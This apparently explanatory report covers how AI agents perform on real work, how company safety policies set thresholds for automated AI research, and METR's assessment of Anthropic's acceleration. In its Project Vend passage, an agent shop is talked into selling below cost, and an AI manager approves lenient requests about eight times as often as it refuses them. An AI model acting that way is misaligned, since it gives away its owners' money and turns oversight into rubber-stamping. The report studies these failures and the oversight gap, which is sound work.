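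The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. METR later estimated GPT-5's time horizon at just over three and a half hours, and a curve with a typical slope through that point gives about a 23% chance of success at 11.5 hours. The actual success rate was less than a tenth of that. Much of the difference must come from the kind of work, because METR's tasks are mainly in software and few of these projects are. Reviewers judged 45.6% of the failures to be below professional standard and 35.7% to be incomplete or malformed. Incomplete or malformed work should be fairly easy to prevent, since a final check can often detect a missing file. Meeting the professional standard requires better work, or a checker that can judge quality as a professional would. All these systems date from 2025, so the scores are a starting point, not a guide to current models.

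Anthropic's Project Vend tested an AI agent on an ongoing job. In spring 2025, the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, let a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and into selling metal cubes for less than they had cost.

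In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius had newer models, better tools and an AI manager named Seymour Cash. The shop mostly stopped losing money, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour Cash supervised poorly. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the shop gave out three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit. Anthropic thought the business might have improved despite the manager. Making Claudius follow fixed procedures helped more, such as looking up a product's price and delivery time before promising either to a customer.

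The manager therefore added little judgment. Approving eight requests out of nine is close to having no check at all, and the refunds suggest that the manager monitored discounts but not what the shop gave away. These were informal trials of a single shop whose customers enjoyed fooling the agent, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 to 41 times too long?

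The writer Ramez Naam used the new company data to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He estimated the time horizon of agents inside OpenAI and Google, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, and compared it with METR's chart. METR had not measured every model, so he estimated each model's benchmark horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the models behind the company data, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds larger gaps, of 111 and 114 times, for the original version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

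His ratios imply in-house horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons this short are still fairly consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The table shows the result of fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's published success rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
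|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is short because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had completed 38% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be even flatter and the 80% horizon would shrink to under seven minutes, even though the agents had done better. At 32%, it would grow to 28 minutes. Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans flatten the curve further, because they put some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones.

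The gap is smaller at 50% success. In METR's measurements, the best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours in November, about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. In-house progress also looks faster at 50%. Naam argues that in-house ability grew far more slowly than forecasts predicted. The implied 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October, but the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's. Changes in what researchers delegated could have affected both in-house horizons.

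One objection is that researchers use a range of models, some of them old or cheap, while METR's chart tracks the best ones. Naam's figures of 33 and 41 allow for this by matching the models. He also gives an unmatched comparison, in which the best model of 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Matching therefore removes about three-quarters of the gap. The 26.7 hours looks too high, because METR's own 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's 2025 study, it was closer to five and a half hours.

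Critics also question the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software. Astra's overall score therefore makes it look somewhat better suited to OpenAI's engineering work than it is. But the two-point difference between Astra's overall and software scores is only half the difference between Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and seems too small to explain a 33-fold gap.

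A related objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has published less detail than OpenAI, and he urges it to release more. Epoch AI's trial gives the objection some support, since Fable 5.2 did much better on real tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a similar index score. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of an employee in that trial.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. METR repairs or removes tasks with faulty instructions, but a researcher may ask for something that no agent could finish alone, because it needs a password, a missing file or a decision from somebody else. If a fifth of requests were like this, a perfect agent could succeed at most 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon would be meaningless. Leaving those requests out of the October figures would raise the horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 and shrink the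 gap from 33 times to about 12. The true share is unknown. It can't exceed 21% for monitoring training runs, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, but it may be higher for other work.

The two sets of hours may also measure different things. METR counts the time a newcomer would take, and in its own trial newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. OpenAI describes its measure only as the time a human would take. If its estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold.

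Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can score, while real work is messy. Results from Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index support this explanation, but it may not account for the whole 33-fold gap, and the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The in-house rates are still the better guide for an owner deciding what to hand over. An agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks may need help with more than half of an experienced employee's three-hour jobs.

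## Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

OpenAI and Google track how much research their agents can do, partly for safety reasons. Their policies, like Anthropic's, call for more precautions once an AI system can do or speed up AI research beyond a stated level. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how close Anthropic was to the level in its policy, and on November 10 Anthropic announced that it had reached that level.

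### Why AI research has its own threshold

AI research is a large project that people can delegate in parts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. If agents can do all four, each new model can help to build the next one faster. Shortages of computing power might slow this feedback, but if it works, AI systems will gain all their other abilities sooner, including those that could help someone build weapons, and the safeguards against those abilities may not be ready in time. Chan and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because its results are harder to measure, and that governments and other institutions will not automatically move faster.

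They also describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. Researchers who delegate most of their work may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes. But agents leave full records, and a company can monitor them constantly, which few human employees would accept.

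### What the three policies compare

The companies compare their systems with different baselines. The table lists Anthropic's threshold as of July 2026, OpenAI's from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from the Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Threshold | Compared with | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rate of progress | AI abilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Risk Reports cover the danger from automated research |
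| OpenAI, High | An assistant | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, relative to 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A scientist, or a rate of progress | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
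| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A rate of progress | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A team of employees | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security still, and the same review |

Anthropic used to compare its models with an employee. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it dramatically accelerated "effective scaling". The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* measured this scaling in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018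 and 2024. The higher level required two years of that growth in one year, a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and kept only the comparison with a rate of progress. Readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that the phrase meant progress in AI abilities as a whole.

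According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The rewritten policy dropped that general promise, although Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from its models. The trust that elects most of its board can ask for outside reviews of those reports.

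OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, put research ability in the same category as a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. The 2025 version gave self-improvement its own category. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of acceleration, and it covered models that could cause such acceleration as well as those that already had. The September version is less exact because it gives no number, and it covers only acceleration that has already happened.

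### How far apart the thresholds are

A good assistant for every researcher and a doubling of progress may sound like similar amounts of help, but the second requires far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training, and AI researchers mainly speed up the first. If algorithms supplied a share s of past growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, multiplying overall progress by g requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

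a = 1 + (g − 1)/s

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure applies if algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, and the higher figure if they account for half. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If computing power matters as much as labour, algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling its speed requires researchers to get nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to around ten, because each further improvement takes more work to find.

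The same formula gives a rough idea of OpenAI's levels. If s is a half and the assistant is as useful as a second researcher, labour doubles, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. The Critical level, a fivefold speed-up, would need 81 times as much labour. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but they suggest that a company could reach OpenAI's High level long before Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's Critical level.

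### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To apply its threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

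Anthropic's public Risk Report of August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed what it calls the early warning threshold.

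That review was part of a larger investigation. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, for a combined time equal to about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also showed METR forecasts for a future model. METR accepted free tokens but no payment, and it did not ask to try the unreleased models.

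Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

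Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the speed of progress. The newer, unreleased models make that explanation less likely. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

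METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that their own work had sped up about 12 times on average, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. However, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure depends on assumed shares.

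Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

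METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Still, METR depends on companies for access, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

### A threshold met on expectation

In the filing for its share offering in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

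Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. This helps because a company that waits for a full year of doubled progress will have little time left to prepare. It also leaves open whether the models Anthropic was already using had crossed the threshold, which METR thought plausible for the July models. Expectations are even harder for outsiders to test than measurements, since Anthropic redacted its forecasts, among other things.

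METR's estimate doesn't settle the question because it covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI abilities as a whole. Gains on well-specified tasks may not carry over to work that depends on judgment. The policy also uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much as its baseline, and progress during METR's comparison period may have been slower.

It is also open to interpretation how much of the acceleration AI must cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Cotra considers the condition met because AI probably explains most of the acceleration. Someone who thinks AI must cause the whole doubling could disagree, although METR's data can't distinguish 1.7 from 2.

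### OpenAI's research intern

In its public goals, OpenAI measures its progress against human employees. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

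OpenAI's definition of the intern covers well-defined tasks of up to a few days, but it gives no success rate and does not limit how much direction people may provide. So a system that occasionally finishes a three-day task after several corrections would qualify.

Reaching the goal does not trigger any safeguards, because it is not a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework's High level describes a mid-career engineer, who needs less direction than an intern. But each researcher can run several agents at once, and several interns might together be as useful as one good engineer, or they might mostly produce work that someone has to correct. To find out, OpenAI would have to measure how much more its researchers achieve than they did in 2024.

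An AI system that could do a researcher's whole job would be much closer to the levels in the last row of the table and to OpenAI's own Critical level. OpenAI would need to decide before 2028 how to recognise such a system, because tests such as PostTrainBench give the agent its goal and measure only how well the agent pursues that goal.

### Research speed and the ability to lead

A company can double its rate of progress without any agent that leads well. For example, people could choose every research question and assign every task, while agents write the code in an hour instead of a day. METR's findings fit this arrangement better than one in which lead agents run the laboratory. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

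A lead agent might plan research and judge results as well as a senior scientist and still not double the rate of progress, because its experiments have to wait for processors. That agent would not meet Anthropic's threshold or Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but it could direct other projects that need less computing power, including harmful ones.

Google DeepMind's automation level comes closest to testing leadership, because a research team has to choose its questions, divide the work and decide which results to believe. The level is also very demanding, since a model must be able to replace *any* such team. A model that could replace most teams but not the hardest to replace would not reach it. None of the five levels in the table marks the point at which an agent can reliably run a project lasting a few weeks with a hundred subagents.

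The effect on speed is still worth measuring, because greater speed brings other dangers forward whether it comes from one excellent lead agent or from thousands of small improvements in people's work. But the effect has many causes and appears late, so a measure of how much of the work AI leads could give an earlier warning. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is already something like this. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. The data cover only a short period of rapid growth, so the date is very uncertain.

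### What outsiders could check

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and how that affects oversight. They think outsiders could start by estimating two of them from public sources, namely the number of researchers at each company and how each company divides its computing power. Both would help rule out explanations for faster progress other than automation. A company that doubled its research staff, for instance, might speed up without any help from AI.

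Public accounts contain little information about how AI companies use computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's amended filing disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, but a total like this does not separate experiments from serving customers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and improving its models, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

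The most useful addition would probably be benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date when most employees could first use each one. Outsiders could then repeat METR's main calculation. A company worried about helping its competitors could publish the scores six months late, though by then its next models might be well advanced.

Other measures on the list relate more directly to leadership. Companies could record how researchers divide their time, how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions, and what agents may do without permission. If researchers spent less time choosing experiments and assigning work, and the results stayed as good, agents would probably be taking over leadership. If only their coding time fell, agents would still be acting as subagents. Chan and colleagues also suggest checking past work to count the errors human reviewers missed, which would show whether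 people were still supervising the research or merely approving it.

Companies may refuse to publish some of this. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and release totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but an industry total could not show whether a particular company had crossed its own threshold. Somebody outside the company has to see its data and be free to report what they contain. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence METR saw but could not publish.
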